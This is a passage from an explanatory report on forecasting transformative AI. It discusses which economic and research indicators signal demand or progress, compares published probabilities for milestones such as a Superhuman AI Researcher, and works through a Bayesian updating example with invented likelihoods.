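Taken alone, OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 suggests weak demand, though some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic. If revenue at both companies stalled for two or three quarters and chip rental prices fell, weak demand would be the most likely explanation.

Growth in training runs can also slow for harmless reasons. 80,000 Hours attributes the slower growth of pretraining to the arrival of more effective uses for compute, such as reinforcement learning. Growth in total training compute can slow too, even while the industry is thriving. If a developer's computing power tripled in a year but the share it used for training halved, its training compute would grow by a factor of 1.5, almost exactly the growth expected in a wait for hardware. The developer's total compute would distinguish the two cases, but companies disclose it only occasionally.

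Lower capital expenditure can also result from a power shortage rather than weak demand. If the grid connection for a company's next site is delayed by two years, the company may postpone its chip order and cut its spending guidance even though it has more customers than it can serve. Rents would stay high in that case, whereas weak demand would push them down. Rising expenditure can overstate how much equipment a company is adding. If spending grows by 40 per cent and equipment prices rise by 20 per cent, the company gets only 17 per cent more equipment.

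The rent for an H100 falls as the chip ages, however strong demand is, so the price of a fixed amount of computing on the newest chips is a better measure of demand. Prices in completed deals are also better evidence than advertised prices, which can be much higher.

Progress is hardest to see when companies keep their best models to themselves. OpenAI said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open mathematics problems, and the twelvefold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff comes from internal models. If companies held back releases for safety reasons, public test scores could level off while research accelerated. Revenue growth might slow at the same time, which would make the near-threshold scenario look like a wait for hardware.

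Reports from inside the companies are the main remedy. In November OpenAI published measures of how much its agents are used, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments are run, and its own version of the capabilities index. Agent use can rise just because agents get cheaper, so the index and the number of useful experiments matter more. Reports from an outside evaluator with access, as METR had at Anthropic, are better still if the company lets the evaluator publish the evidence.

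Averaging many indicators does not solve these problems. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with AI 2027, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project estimated 70 to 90 per cent overall, with the speed-up of research much further behind than the other measures. METR's report then implied that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either research had accelerated abruptly or the August estimate was badly wrong, and neither was apparent from the average.

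### Present probabilities

Forecasters often appear to disagree because they are predicting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the development of an AI system, its effects on the physical world, and the point at which people can no longer change the outcome. The forecasts below are all about what AI can do or could cause.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that has one would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive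 tasks people typically can. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Fast: AI that can cause transformative effects | Within a few years, before progress slows around 2029 | 40% |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Medium: the same, after progress begins to slow | Before 2036 | 30% |
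| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Everything else, including the long future | None | 30% |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65%, provisionally |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | More likely than not |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65%, depending on the forecaster |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | A little under 50% |

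The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and 80,000 Hours assumes no major pause. None of the forecasts depends on how developers pay for scaling.

The definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a more demanding milestone than AI with transformative effects, and its deadline is earlier, yet the top of the AI Futures Project's range is well above 40 per cent. The estimates differ partly because 80,000 Hours published its figures before METR's report on Anthropic, which did the most to change the AI Futures Project's view. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

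Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI alone. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved to February 2027. Adding an assumed 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of those runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are large shifts to base on one company's results, most of which are redacted.

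Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but he warns that some people are overreacting and thinks much of the change should have come months earlier. Dwarkesh Patel had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The recent record favours the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within 6 to 18 months. Compute and revenue were growing extremely fast during this period, so the record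 is weaker evidence about how forecasters would err in a slowdown.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each scenario when an indicator provides new evidence. It multiplies each scenario's probability by the likelihood of the evidence in that scenario, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The example below starts from 80,000 Hours' probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent and uses invented likelihoods.

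In 2027, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic might grow less than 1.5-fold while METR's researchers still find none of the models' evaluation designs useful. We assign this combined outcome a probability of 0.1 in the fast scenario, 0.5 in the medium one and 0.8 in the remaining cases.

| Future | Before | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 9% |
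| Medium | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Other, including long | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 56% |

The products add up to 0.43, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The fast future becomes much less likely, but it remains possible because a developer might have made great progress on models it had not released.

The result depends a good deal on the starting probabilities, and 80,000 Hours says its own can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast future started at 65 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other two scenarios, the same evidence would reduce it to 22 per cent. If it started at 15 per cent, it would fall to 3 per cent.

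Counting related evidence twice is an easier mistake to make. Suppose that capital expenditure guidance also fell, and a forecaster applied the same three likelihoods again. The probability of the fast future would drop to about 1 per cent. But companies would probably have cut their guidance because revenue was weak, so the cut would add little new evidence. The forecaster should instead use the chance of a cut in each future given that revenue has already disappointed. If a cut was nearly certain in all three, the probabilities should stay close to 9, 35 and 56 per cent.
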